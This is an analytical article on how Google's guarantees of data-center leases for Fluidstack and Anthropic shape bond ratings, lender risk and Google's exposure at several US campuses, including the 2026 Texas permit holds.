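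In November 2025, Cipher announced $1.4 billion of project notes paying 7.125% and due in 2030. Fitch rated them BB-, three steps below investment grade, because of what it called elevated completion risk, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Fitch was mainly worried about the schedule, with tenants due to move in the following summer.

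Fitch had rated TeraWulf's October bonds one step higher, yet Cipher paid 0.6 percentage points less. TeraWulf's bond sale was more than twice as large and one of the first of its kind, which may explain part of the gap. Investors may also have cared more about Google's involvement than about the one-step difference in rating.

### River Bend: a guarantee of the whole lease

Google promised far more at River Bend, a campus in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. On December 17, 2025, Hut 8 (2025) announced that Fluidstack would lease 245 megawatts there for 15 years. The rent rises 3% a year and totals $7.0 billion, which works out to about $376 million in the first year and $569 million in the last.

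The lease is "triple net", meaning that the tenant also pays costs such as property tax and insurance, so Hut 8 expects to keep $6.9 billion of the $7.0 billion. Google backs the rent for the full 15 years, along with these other costs. Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, put the other costs, including power, at about $2 billion, 张 reports. That would bring Google's promise to around $9 billion, not counting a further backstop that Hut 8 expected for Fluidstack's payments under a separate contract to operate the site.

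The guaranteed rent is more than twice the $3.25 billion project debt. The guarantee covers about $29 million of rent per megawatt, compared with about $8 million at Abernathy and Barber Lake.

#### Who benefits from the larger guarantee

If Fluidstack failed after five years, it would still owe about $5.0 billion in rent for the remaining ten. River Bend's outstanding debt would then be about $2.5 billion, if its bonds are repaid in 15 equal annual installments from the start of the lease.

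Under a guarantee equal to the debt, Google could pay the $2.5 billion and owe nothing more. The lenders would be repaid, and Hut 8 would have an empty, debt-free building, possibly with Google as a part-owner. Under the River Bend guarantee, Google would owe the $5.0 billion as it fell due. About $3.4 billion of that would go to the lenders as principal and interest, and most of the remaining $1.6 billion would go to Hut 8.

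The smaller guarantees mainly protect lenders, while the River Bend guarantee also protects the developer's profit. The River Bend guarantee would cost Google much less than $5.0 billion if Google used the building or found another tenant. At the other sites, Google might pay more than the announced backstop if it took over the lease, which it can do at Lake Mariner.

#### Why these bonds were investment grade

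The notes' BBB- rating is eight steps below S&P's AA+ rating for Alphabet. The size of the guarantee and several other terms made the notes safer than those at Abernathy and Barber Lake.

Late construction is less risky for lenders at River Bend. Fitch noted that a major delay does not release either side from its obligations, according to 张. If a tenant can cancel because a building is late, lenders can end up with no lease and no guarantee when the project is already in trouble.

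The construction contract also has a guaranteed maximum price, and the project repays the debt in full from its income, Clifford Chance reports. The engineering company Jacobs is responsible for everything from design to start-up, according to King & Spalding, a law firm involved in the project. The notes mature in 2042, so Hut 8, unlike the owners of the other three sites, does not have to find new lenders after five years.

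Investors seem to trust a Google guarantee almost as much as a direct lease with a highly rated hyperscaler. About six weeks after the River Bend sale, Hut 8 sold bonds for Beacon Point, a Texas site that such a hyperscaler leases itself. Clifford Chance found that investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest on those bonds than on River Bend's. On $3.25 billion, that would save only $6.5 million a year.

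If the comparison is fair, a Google guarantee of the whole lease is almost as good as having a hyperscaler as the tenant. The timing and some construction terms also differed, so the comparison is far from a clean test. The law firm considers the prices consistent with a reward for the stronger tenant, but not proof of one.

### Meridian Arc: the largest loan and the thinnest equity

Meridian Arc HoldCo is building two data centers, of 245 and 185 megawatts, on about 140 acres in Sullivan County, Indiana. Fluidstack owns 49.9% of Meridian's parent company and will lease both buildings. The other 50.1% belongs to Next Frontier, which is linked to the investment firm Coatue, an investor in Anthropic. The lease runs for 15 years, according to *Fluidstack* in the data-center directory Baxtel.

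In April 2026 the company sold $5.7 billion of five-year notes at 6.25%. Cahill (2026) called it the largest high-yield bond offering for a data-center project so far. The money pays for land, construction, an electrical substation, and debt reserves, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo’s US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026).

Meridian Arc's owners put in about $505 million at closing, so debt covers 92% of the cost, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. Debt covers about 74% of the cost at Abernathy, and Hut 8 planned for up to 85% at River Bend. Meridian Arc's interest is about $356 million a year, and its first data hall isn't due to open until July 2027. By then the project will owe around $445 million in interest without having collected any rent.

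Two Fitch analysts told New Project Media that the BB rating depends on Google's guarantee of Fluidstack's lease, since Fluidstack has no rating of its own. The companies have not announced how much Google guaranteed or what it received in return. If Google capped its guarantee at the amount of the debt, as at Abernathy, the cap would be $5.7 billion, but it might instead have guaranteed the whole lease, as at River Bend.

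#### If construction costs too much

Fitch was worried about construction because the owners and the contractor, Arco, have little experience with data centers, the schedule is aggressive, and there is no guaranteed maximum price.

The lease offers some protection against cost overruns because the rent depends on what the buildings cost. If the agreed return were 10%, for example, a $100 million overrun would add $10 million a year to Fluidstack's rent. S&P said the project can recover overruns through rent up to a cost of $18 million per megawatt. The current budget is about $14.4 million per megawatt, including financing costs, although S&P may count costs differently.

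But higher rent in 2028 would come too late to pay contractors in 2027, so the project still has to find the extra cash during construction. Each of the two owners has promised up to $100 million to finish the buildings. Together, they would cover an overrun of about 3% beyond any contingency already in the budget.

Half of that promise comes from Fluidstack. If Fluidstack ran out of money during construction, the project would lose its future tenant and one of the two companies that are supposed to pay for overruns. Google's guarantee would not cover these losses if it takes effect only when rent payments begin, as it does at Lake Mariner.

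#### Why junk bonds cost about as much as investment-grade ones

Meridian Arc's notes have a junk rating, but their interest rate is only 0.06 percentage points higher than the rate on the debt River Bend sold the same month. The difference is probably this small mainly because River Bend borrowed until 2042 and Meridian Arc only until 2031, and investors usually want a higher rate for lending over a longer period.

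River Bend's interest rate is also fixed. Meridian Arc will have collected less than four years of rent when its notes come due, and must then refinance most of $5.7 billion. If rates have risen by two percentage points by then, its annual interest would increase by as much as $114 million.

### Why only some developers gave warrants

TeraWulf and Cipher both gave Google warrants in return for guarantees that roughly matched their project debt. Hut 8 gave no warrants, although its guarantee was more than twice its debt. This suggests that the warrants were not simply payment for Google's risk, because Hut 8 would then have paid the most.

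People familiar with the River Bend deal told The Information it was an exception that Google is unlikely to repeat, 张 reports. They did not explain why Google agreed to it. Hut 8 may have had more bargaining power by December 2025, when AI companies were competing hard for sites with electricity. Hut 8 had secured 330 megawatts from the utility Entergy for the first phase, and the campus could grow by another 1,000 megawatts. Fluidstack has the right to make the first offer for that extra capacity.

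Ownership probably matters too. TeraWulf and Cipher had publicly traded shares to offer, which Google could later sell. Meridian Arc's owners are private, and at Abernathy the stake that might have served as a fee went to Fluidstack.

Warrants are a side benefit for Google. Two people told The Information that Google estimates internally that future TPU sales will bring in far more than the lease guarantees could cost. That is a good argument for the program as a whole, but if Anthropic stopped buying, Google would lose TPU revenue at about the time its guarantees came due.

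### Whose failure makes Google pay

In many of these projects, Anthropic pays Fluidstack for computing power. Fluidstack fills the building with TPUs, runs it, and uses part of Anthropic's money to pay rent to the project company. The project company pays its lenders and passes the rest to its owners. The chips have separate financing, often with a guarantee from Broadcom.

Google has to pay if Fluidstack defaults on its rent. A default by Anthropic does not by itself trigger Google's guarantee, because Fluidstack owes the rent whether or not its customer pays.

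Fluidstack could not pay the rent for long. Once Lake Mariner, Abernathy, Barber Lake and River Bend are all running, its rent there will average about $1.9 billion a year, not counting Meridian Arc. In July 2026 it raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). That money would cover about five months of rent at the four sites, and the valuation was less than the total rent Fluidstack had promised at Abernathy alone.

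When Google's managers consider a guarantee, they focus on the risk that the final customer, rather than Fluidstack, will default or go bankrupt, according to The Information's sources. Although Fluidstack holds the lease, Google is relying mostly on Anthropic's ability to pay.

Fluidstack could also fail while Anthropic was doing well, perhaps because Fluidstack had misjudged its costs or lost money on another project. Google would then have to pay, but its loss might be small because it could take over buildings that Anthropic still wanted to use.

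A collapse at Anthropic would be much worse, because Fluidstack could default at several sites within months and Google would face all those claims together. New tenants would also be hard to find. Fitch's Anubhav Arora told New Project Media that when demand weakens, remote buildings designed only for training AI are harder to fill than sites near large populations.

If the developer Cipher went bankrupt while Fluidstack was still paying rent, Google would owe nothing. The rent could still repay the noteholders, although the parent company's bankruptcy might make the building harder to run.

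Most of the guarantees had not taken effect by August 2026. The Information's sources said that month that none had, because the projects were still under construction, although TeraWulf had delivered its first Lake Mariner building in July.

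## Hubbard, Texas: a guarantee of rent and power in return for a stake

The developer Nexus Data Centers is building a campus with its own gas-fired power plant at Hubbard, about 70 miles south of Dallas. Anthropic itself is the tenant, so Google's exposure under its guarantee depends directly on whether Anthropic pays. *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026), published by Quartz at the end of July, reported that Nexus was in advanced talks to borrow $15 billion from banks led by Morgan Stanley, more than twice what Meridian Arc raised in April. Nexus and Anthropic declined to comment, and most of what is known about the deal comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, CNBC, Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

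### A loan meant to be temporary

The bank financing consists of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, according to Quartz, which cited Reuters. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that covers a borrower until long-term investors are ready to lend, and the borrower usually repays it by selling bonds. The revolving credit facility lets Nexus borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit, which would be about $1 billion if the two parts add up to $15 billion.

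Nexus draws the money in stages as construction progresses, according to *Who is really risking their cash on Anthropic's Texas data center?* (Boolchandani, 2026), which recounts the Financial Times' reporting. At Abernathy, by contrast, the project company borrowed everything at the start.

Suppose Nexus spends $14 billion evenly over two years, pays 7% interest, and could earn 4% on idle cash. Borrowing everything on the first day would cost $1.4 billion in interest, net of earnings on the idle cash. Borrowing as it builds would cost $980 million, but Nexus would have to sell new debt later, when the market may be worse.

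The plan was for Nexus to sell bonds as it drew the loan and repay the banks with the proceeds. The banks never planned to keep the loan because they have to set aside capital against every loan they hold, and lending to a little-known developer for an unfinished campus ties up a lot of it. Boolchandani points out that the first bond buyers would be lending against the least finished buildings, and the last against buildings that were almost ready.

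Bloomberg's sources expected high-yield bonds later in 2026, but Nexus first needed a credit rating, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026).

Banks had already spent months trying to sell more than $50 billion of construction loans for data centers leased to Oracle, Boolchandani writes. They found too few buyers for some of the loans and had to pay other investors to take on part of the risk. The Oracle debt was investment grade, while the Financial Times expected Nexus's bonds to be junk.

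#### The riskier loan beneath it

In August, investors led by Eagle Point Credit Management lent about $1.3 billion more, bringing the package to roughly $16 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026). Eagle Point said the loan completed the financing for the campus's first phase and allowed Nexus to make its final investment decision.

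The loan from Eagle Point's group is mezzanine debt, which ranks below the banks' senior debt and usually pays more interest. Eagle Point calls it a "HoldCo" loan, meaning the borrower is a holding company above the project. The holding company can pay Eagle Point's group only from what the project has left after paying the senior lenders.

In September 2025, Eagle Point planned to lend about $150 million, secured on the land. The loan grew almost ninefold over the following months. 凤凰网 reports that the financing became much easier to arrange once Anthropic had become the main tenant and Google had agreed to provide its guarantee.

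### What Google guarantees

Google backs Anthropic's obligations under four leases and under the contracts to buy electricity from the campus's power plant, which will generate up to 1.6 gigawatts. According to the Financial Times, the guarantee starts only when the data center is built and operating.

Bloomberg's sources said instead that Google had guaranteed the senior debt. If that were literally true, Google would have to repay the lenders even if Nexus never finished the campus. The expected junk rating makes this unlikely, because a bond that Google guaranteed outright should have a rating close to Google's. More likely, Google promised to cover rent and power payments large enough to repay the senior debt.

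Reuters reported that Google limited its support to the minimum the lenders required. The amount is not public. If the lenders required enough to repay the bank debt, as at Lake Mariner and Abernathy, Google's guarantee would be about $15 billion, nearly five times its backstop at Lake Mariner. A guarantee of every lease in full, as at River Bend, would probably be much larger.

A guarantee that covered only the senior debt would do little for Eagle Point's group of mezzanine lenders. If Anthropic left and Google paid only what the banks or bondholders were owed, the group's repayment would depend on what someone would pay for an empty data center and its power plant.

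### Why guaranteeing power adds a separate risk

A power-purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity. A power plant's lenders rely on it much as a data center's lenders rely on the lease. Such contracts often include a charge for fuel and a fixed charge for the plant, which the customer owes even when it uses no electricity.

Google also backs power costs at River Bend, but the electricity there comes from Entergy, a utility with many other customers. The Hubbard plant is "behind the meter", meaning it supplies the campus directly rather than through the grid. If the computers stop, the plant loses its main, and perhaps only, customer.

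Suppose the campus uses 1,000 megawatts on average and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, half for fuel and half for the plant. The power bill is about $526 million a year. If Anthropic defaults and the computers stop, the plant no longer burns gas for them, but it still costs about $263 million a year. With ten years left on the contract, that adds up to $2.6 billion on top of the rent.

Fuel costs make Google's exposure harder to predict. A lease fixes the rent years in advance, but the price of gas can double within months. If the power contracts pass fuel costs on to Anthropic, Google would be guaranteeing a bill of unknown size. Its risk depends on how the contracts split those costs and whether the guarantee has a cap.

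After a default, Google would also have to deal with two assets, the buildings and the power plant. It could take over the buildings and use the electricity itself, making the power payments an ordinary running cost. But if it paid to end the leases, it might still owe money for a plant that supplied nobody, unless its guarantee let it end both sets of contracts together. The plant would be worth more if it could sell electricity to the Texas grid, so a good grid connection would reduce Google's possible losses.

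The plant adds a construction risk. If the buildings were ready but the turbines were a year late, Anthropic could not run its computers, and a guarantee that begins when the campus is operating might not begin. Boolchandani, citing the Financial Times, writes that Meta's Project Walleye, which also included on-site power, had to offer investors a higher yield because of this risk.

### What a fifth of the project is worth

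Reuters reported that Google expected to receive about 20% of the data-center and power project in return for its support. A stake in a single campus would be much harder to sell than the warrants Google took at Lake Mariner, but it would entitle Google to about a fifth of what the project earns after costs and debt payments.

The Lake Mariner warrants were worth about 16% of Google's guarantee when the parties signed. If Google has guaranteed $15 billion at Hubbard, a fee at the same rate would be $2.4 billion. A 20% stake is worth that much only if the project's equity is worth $12 billion. With about $16 billion of debt, the campus and power plant would have to be worth roughly $28 billion.

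That seems like a lot for a project that is still under construction, so Google probably accepted a smaller fee for its risk than it got from TeraWulf. It had other reasons to agree. Anthropic plans to fill the campus with Google's TPUs, which Anthropic is financing through a separate arrangement with Broadcom. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more.

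Like the TeraWulf warrants, the stake would lose much of its value just when Google had to pay, and Google's shares in Anthropic would presumably fall too.

### What Texas put on hold

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Abbott said so much new demand could endanger the grid's stability.

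The audit covers electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership, effects on neighbors, and how much of its own power each project will generate. ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that fails to comply. The queue contained more than 1,800 projects, and Abbott set no date for finishing the audit, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026).

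The governor's order held up approvals for grid connections, and ERCOT temporarily paused its studies of projects that would draw 75 megawatts or more. The order was narrower than the headline on the governor's announcement, which said that the audit had to come before "any data center project moves forward". Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development". About 300 large data centers could face delays, while many others were outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

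In September, Abbott made the hold much broader. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no more permits to data-center projects until the audits were complete, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, September 21, 2026). The agency's permits cover air pollution from gas plants and backup generators, and stormwater runoff from construction sites.

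The campaign group Public Citizen found that the agency had approved at least six stormwater permits after the order, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). On October 20, the agency said it had suspended them. A developer that got its permit after September 21 therefore could not be sure of keeping it.

The permit hold ended after about eight weeks. By November 18, the agency was reviewing data-center permits again, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The grid audit was on a separate schedule. In August, ERCOT told regulators that the audit would take several months but less than nine. A week later, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish by December.

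### Whether the hold stops Hubbard

The grid audit alone should not stop the Hubbard campus, because the campus does not need the grid as its main source of power, but it could delay a backup connection. According to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, the campus would stay connected to the grid without depending on it. That description may be out of date, since it also gives the project's size as 600 megawatts, while later reports give 1.6 gigawatts. Without a backup connection, Nexus would need more spare turbines to keep the computers running during repairs.

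The lenders' actions also suggest that the audit did not stop the project. Eagle Point announced its loan on August 19, more than two weeks after Abbott's order. Its group faced the greatest risk of loss among the lenders because the banks would be repaid first, but it still went ahead, and Nexus made its final investment decision.

The September order was a bigger threat. A gas-burning plant needs an air permit, and clearing a large site requires a stormwater permit. The order could have halted part of the first phase for up to eight weeks if Nexus still needed a permit for it, but would have changed little if Nexus already had them all.

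Later phases of the campus face a longer-term political risk. Abbott is leaving office, and the governor-elect has called for a moratorium on new data centers, according to *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026). A moratorium might spare buildings already under construction, but it could keep Nexus from adding others on its 2,900 acres.

### The delayed bonds

The banks had planned to sell the first $5 billion to $7 billion of bonds, equal to about a third to a half of the bridge loan, in September. By late October, according to press reports, they had delayed the sale. Abbott stopped the Texas permits that month, which gave investors an obvious reason to wait. Nexus's need for a credit rating and the slow sale of the Oracle loans could also have contributed to the delay.

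The bridge loan pays for construction and the bonds would only replace it, so the delay does not in itself leave Nexus without money to build. But the banks still hold a risk they had expected to pass on, and Nexus does not yet know what its long-term debt will cost. One extra percentage point of interest on $14 billion would add $140 million a year.

A construction delay would be worse. If Nexus had drawn $6 billion at 7%, each month of delay would cost it $35 million in interest, with no rent coming in and Google's guarantee not yet in force.

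If Texas had stopped the power plant for good, the guarantee might never have taken effect. The owners would have lost their money first, then Eagle Point's group, and then the banks. The $1.3 billion mezzanine loan makes up only about 8% of the package, so it would have protected the banks from only a small part of the loss. Google would have shared in the loss only through the 20% stake it received for its guarantee.

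## Hawesville, Kentucky: the November 2026 agreement

At Hawesville, as at Hubbard, Anthropic rents the buildings itself, and Google has promised to step in if Anthropic stops paying. Outsiders know much more about this deal than about Hubbard because TeraWulf, a listed company, must disclose its main contracts. Under the deal's most unusual term, Google's support reportedly ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028, the year the last building is due to open.

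### From aluminum smelter to Anthropic lease

Century Aluminum's smelter at Hawesville operated from 1969 to 2022, according to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026 and calls it the Justified Data Campus.

TeraWulf began spending before it had a tenant. In March it gave the engineering company Fluor limited permission to start work. It also arranged a $500 million bridge loan for the site, according to a company filing on Boardroom Alpha. Its subsidiary Raylan Data could draw the loan in stages over 364 days. Another subsidiary, Justified DataPower, signed as "Real Estate Guarantor", so it probably owns the land.

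In April, TeraWulf sold new shares at $19 each, partly to repay the bridge loan and partly to build at Hawesville, 智东西 reports. By the close on November 4, the shares had fallen to $11.70. At that price, raising $1 billion would have required about 85 million shares, compared with 53 million at $19.

Lenders could not rely on TeraWulf alone to support a campus costing more than $4 billion. At the end of March, it had $7.1 billion of liabilities and $7.0 billion of assets, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Reports Q1 2026 Results and New Revolving Credit Facility*. Roughly $1 billion of the liabilities came from Google's Lake Mariner warrants, which overstate its financial weakness because TeraWulf would settle them in shares. Even without the warrants, its net assets were only about $1 billion.

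Anthropic was also looking for a guarantor. In June, its executives were discussing having Google guarantee the company's lease payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), which cited The Information. Google declined to comment on what it called rumors or speculation.

On July 6, TeraWulf announced that Anthropic had leased about 401 megawatts of critical IT load at Hawesville for 20 years. The rent totals about $19 billion, an average of $950 million a year, or $2.4 million per megawatt. The original leases at Lake Mariner average $1.9 million per megawatt a year, though annual increases may explain some of the difference because they have more time to build up in a longer lease. Anthropic can extend the Hawesville lease twice, by five years each time, according to 智通财经's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场*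 (2026).

TeraWulf said in July that it expected investment-grade support for the lease but did not say who would provide it, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. Investors did not learn the guarantor's name or terms for four months. Skibell (2026) reported in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that the site had also drawn local opposition.

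### What Google agreed to

TeraWulf disclosed three credit support agreements on November 4, one for each building. Google and Anthropic signed all three with TeraWulf, Raylan Data and Justified DataPower, according to 智东西's summary of the terms.

#### When Google has to step in

Google's obligation begins if Anthropic misses payments or becomes insolvent. After receiving the required notice, Google can pay the rent due and replace Anthropic as the tenant. Under certain conditions, it can pay a termination fee instead. These conditions may be similar to those at Lake Mariner, which depend on how old the lease is and how much of the building's power the installed equipment can use.

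Anthropic's failure triggers the guarantee, and TeraWulf's does not, although ServerNews described Google as taking responsibility for TeraWulf's own debt.

If Google took over the leases, the bondholders could be safer than they were before the default. The rent would then come from Google, whose senior debt S&P rates AA+ and Moody's rates Aa2, instead of from Anthropic.

Griffin reported that the termination fee would go toward the project's debt. Google could then take equity in Raylan Data. Under the Lake Mariner formula, Google's share is the fee divided by the development cost. If Hawesville uses the same formula and the campus costs $4.5 billion, a $4 billion fee would give Google 89% of Raylan. TeraWulf would keep a small share of three empty buildings with very little debt.

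#### How much Google could have to pay

On the day of the announcement, 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026) reported that Google would back only some of Anthropic's obligations. 智东西's account of the agreements does not state a dollar cap. Moadel's summary calls the deal a "$19 billion Anthropic lease guarantee", but that figure is the total rent over 20 years.

Google would pay $19 billion only if Anthropic defaulted as soon as the leases began and Google then kept all three buildings for 20 years. In that case Google would also have 401 megawatts of data centers to use or sublet, so its loss would be much smaller than its payments.

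The debt is a better guide to the size of the termination fee, since the fee goes toward repaying it. TeraWulf plans to borrow about $5 billion, so a fee that covered all of it would start near that amount and shrink as TeraWulf repaid the principal. This is an estimate, but it fits Google's earlier deals at Lake Mariner and Abernathy, where the announced backstops equaled the face value of the project debt.

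#### When the guarantee starts

Google's guarantee for each building takes effect when the building's last data hall reaches its commencement date. Anthropic starts paying rent earlier, as it receives each hall, so TeraWulf and its lenders will collect some rent that Google does not back.

Suppose a building has four equal halls. Three open in December 2027, but the fourth opens six months late. If each building accounts for a third of the campus's average rent, Anthropic would owe about $119 million for the three open halls over those six months. If Anthropic stopped paying during that period, Google would owe nothing.

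At Hawesville, one late hall delays Google's support for the whole building. Halls in the same building can open at different times, as at Lake Mariner's CB-4.

#### When the guarantee ends

Google backs Anthropic's rent until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, according to Faisal, whose article draws on the Financial Times. None of Google's earlier guarantees is known to end this way. Such a clause would have had little point for Fluidstack, which has no credit rating.

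A lot depends on what rating counts as "strong". Investment grade begins at BBB−, and a company with that rating can lose investment-grade status with a single downgrade. A lender would probably want something higher, such as BBB+ or A−, before giving up a guarantor rated AA+. If the contract requires A−, Anthropic would have to rise three notches after reaching investment grade, which could take years.

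The three-month wait protects lenders if an agency quickly reverses its rating, but not if Anthropic is downgraded in the fourth month. A clause reinstating Google's backstop would cover that case, but the published accounts don't mention one.

#### Who pays Google

Faisal reported that Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google a fee for the guarantee. The amount and how they split it are not public. Unlike at Lake Mariner, Google took no TeraWulf warrants. It also took no share of the project, though it reportedly expects one at Hubbard.

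TeraWulf had good reason to prefer a fee to warrants, since the Lake Mariner warrants had roughly doubled in value by September 2026. A fee gives Google less if the project does well, but unlike warrants, it keeps its value if Anthropic fails.

At the Lake Mariner rate of 1.6% a year, guaranteeing $5 billion would cost $80 million a year. If Google charges by the year, Anthropic and TeraWulf both save money when the rating comes early. Google would earn more if the rating came late, but would also be guaranteeing a weaker company for longer.

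### Who bears the risk that Anthropic stops paying

TeraWulf plans to deliver the buildings in stages from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. If construction stays on schedule and Anthropic gets its rating in 2028, the risk of a default moves from TeraWulf and its lenders to Google and then back.

| Period | Rent Anthropic owes | Who loses if Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to late 2027 | None | TeraWulf and its lenders, who would have unfinished buildings and no tenant |
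| Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Rent on each hall that has opened | Google for completed buildings, TeraWulf and its lenders for the others |
| Mid-2028 until the rating has lasted three months | Full rent | Google, within the limits of the agreements |
| From then until the initial leases end in 2047 or 2048 | Full rent | TeraWulf and its lenders |

During the first period, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk that TeraWulf does not finish the buildings and the risk that Anthropic fails before it moves in. If Anthropic failed in the summer of 2027, the lenders would have no rent and no guarantor, even if construction were on schedule.

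#### If the rating comes in 2028

The guarantee could be very short. Suppose TeraWulf finishes the first building at the end of December 2027, the second at the end of March 2028 and the third at the end of June. The guarantee would then last this long:

| Anthropic gets a qualifying rating | First building | Second building | Third building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2028 | 3 months | None | None |
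| Start of July 2028 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| End of December 2028 | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If TeraWulf is right about 2028, Google would guarantee the 20-year lease for at most 15 months, and possibly not at all. A construction delay would shorten that period, because it would delay the start of the guarantee but not necessarily the rating.

The guarantee could still be worth a lot to lenders, who have to decide in December 2026 whether to finance buildings that open in 2028. Anthropic's own credit should support the rent if it is a strong company by then, but the lenders don't know whether it will be. If Anthropic takes longer than expected to become creditworthy, Google's credit will support the rent instead.

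That insurance does not cover a decline in Anthropic's finances after Google leaves. Suppose Anthropic gets its rating in July 2028, Google leaves at the end of September, and Anthropic runs into financial trouble in 2030. About 18 years of the leases and more than $16 billion of rent would remain, and TeraWulf and its lenders would have to deal with Anthropic without Google's backing. Over 20 years, a loss of this kind seems more likely than a default in the few months when Google is responsible.

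#### If the rating never comes

If Anthropic never earns a strong enough rating, Google could remain its guarantor until the first 20-year term ends in 2047 or 2048. Lease extensions could run as late as 2058, but the guarantee may not cover them.

The table below shows how much money would be at stake, assuming the rent is the same every year and TeraWulf repays $5 billion at 7% interest in 20 equal annual payments. TeraWulf would probably have to refinance to spread repayment over 20 years.

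| Anthropic defaults | Rent remaining | Debt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| As the leases begin | $19.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| After 5 years | $14.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| After 10 years | $9.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| After 15 years | $4.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

After five years, Google might be able to choose between paying a fee of about $4.3 billion and taking over the leases, with rent of $950 million a year for the remaining 15 years. Spread over those 15 years at 7% interest, the fee is equivalent to about $472 million a year, or half the rent. Google would therefore do better to take over the leases if it could recover more than half the rent by using or subletting the buildings. Google would also receive equity if it paid the fee, which makes paying somewhat more attractive.

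Google could probably recover that much if Anthropic had failed through its own mistakes. If the whole AI industry slumped, Google would have too many data centers of its own, and paying the fee would look much better. But the agreements allow the fee only under certain conditions, so Google might have to take the buildings anyway.

The chance of a default during the guarantee also depends on how long the guarantee lasts. If Anthropic had a 2% chance of defaulting each year, the chance of a default would be about 1.5% over nine months and 33% over 20 years. A company that still lacked a strong rating after many years would probably be riskier than that. At 4% a year, the chance over 20 years would be 56%.

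The rating condition works against Google because the guarantee ends quickly if Anthropic's credit becomes strong and continues if it stays weak. Google would remain guarantor for many years only in the cases where it was most likely to have to pay. A forecast that the guarantee will last a few months is therefore a poor guide to how much Google could lose.

### Anthropic as a debtor

Whether the guarantee lasts for months or decades depends on how rating agencies judge Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that pace, the average annual rent at Hawesville would equal 1.4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue of $68 billion.

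Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its rent.

Long leases such as Hawesville might help with that problem. If the campus replaces expensive short-term computing, Anthropic's costs could fall. Anthropic would also lose flexibility, because a company can let a short contract expire when demand drops but still owes the rent on a 20-year lease.

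Anthropic has many other bills to pay. It disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $89.5 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. The real schedule may be longer, and Anthropic may be able to cancel some contracts. But it evidently made these commitments expecting to become much larger, and it could have trouble meeting them if it merely stopped growing. Its quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

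Anthropic has a lot of cash to fall back on. It raised $65 billion from investors in May, according to Reuters, and about $81 billion more when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Faisal. The listing was the largest initial public offering on record. The two sums together equal about 150 years of rent at Hawesville, but only 16% of the spending commitments.

A default in the next year or two therefore seems unlikely, but the 2030s and 2040s are less certain. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* points out that the deal assumes Anthropic will still exist and be much larger in 20 years, which is a long time given how fast AI is changing. Epoch AI explains that Google has a longer record and more varied sources of cash than Anthropic, so investors have more evidence that it can keep its promises through bad years.

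Faisal reported that Blackstone doubts Anthropic will get an investment-grade rating quickly. That is consistent with TeraWulf's forecast, which puts the rating more than a year after the listing. But if the first rating is late, a strong one will probably come later still. Anthropic could get a BBB− rating in 2028 without releasing Google from its backstop. TeraWulf's forecast seems possible but optimistic, and TeraWulf would benefit if it came true because TeraWulf helps pay Google's fee.

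### The $5 billion bond sale

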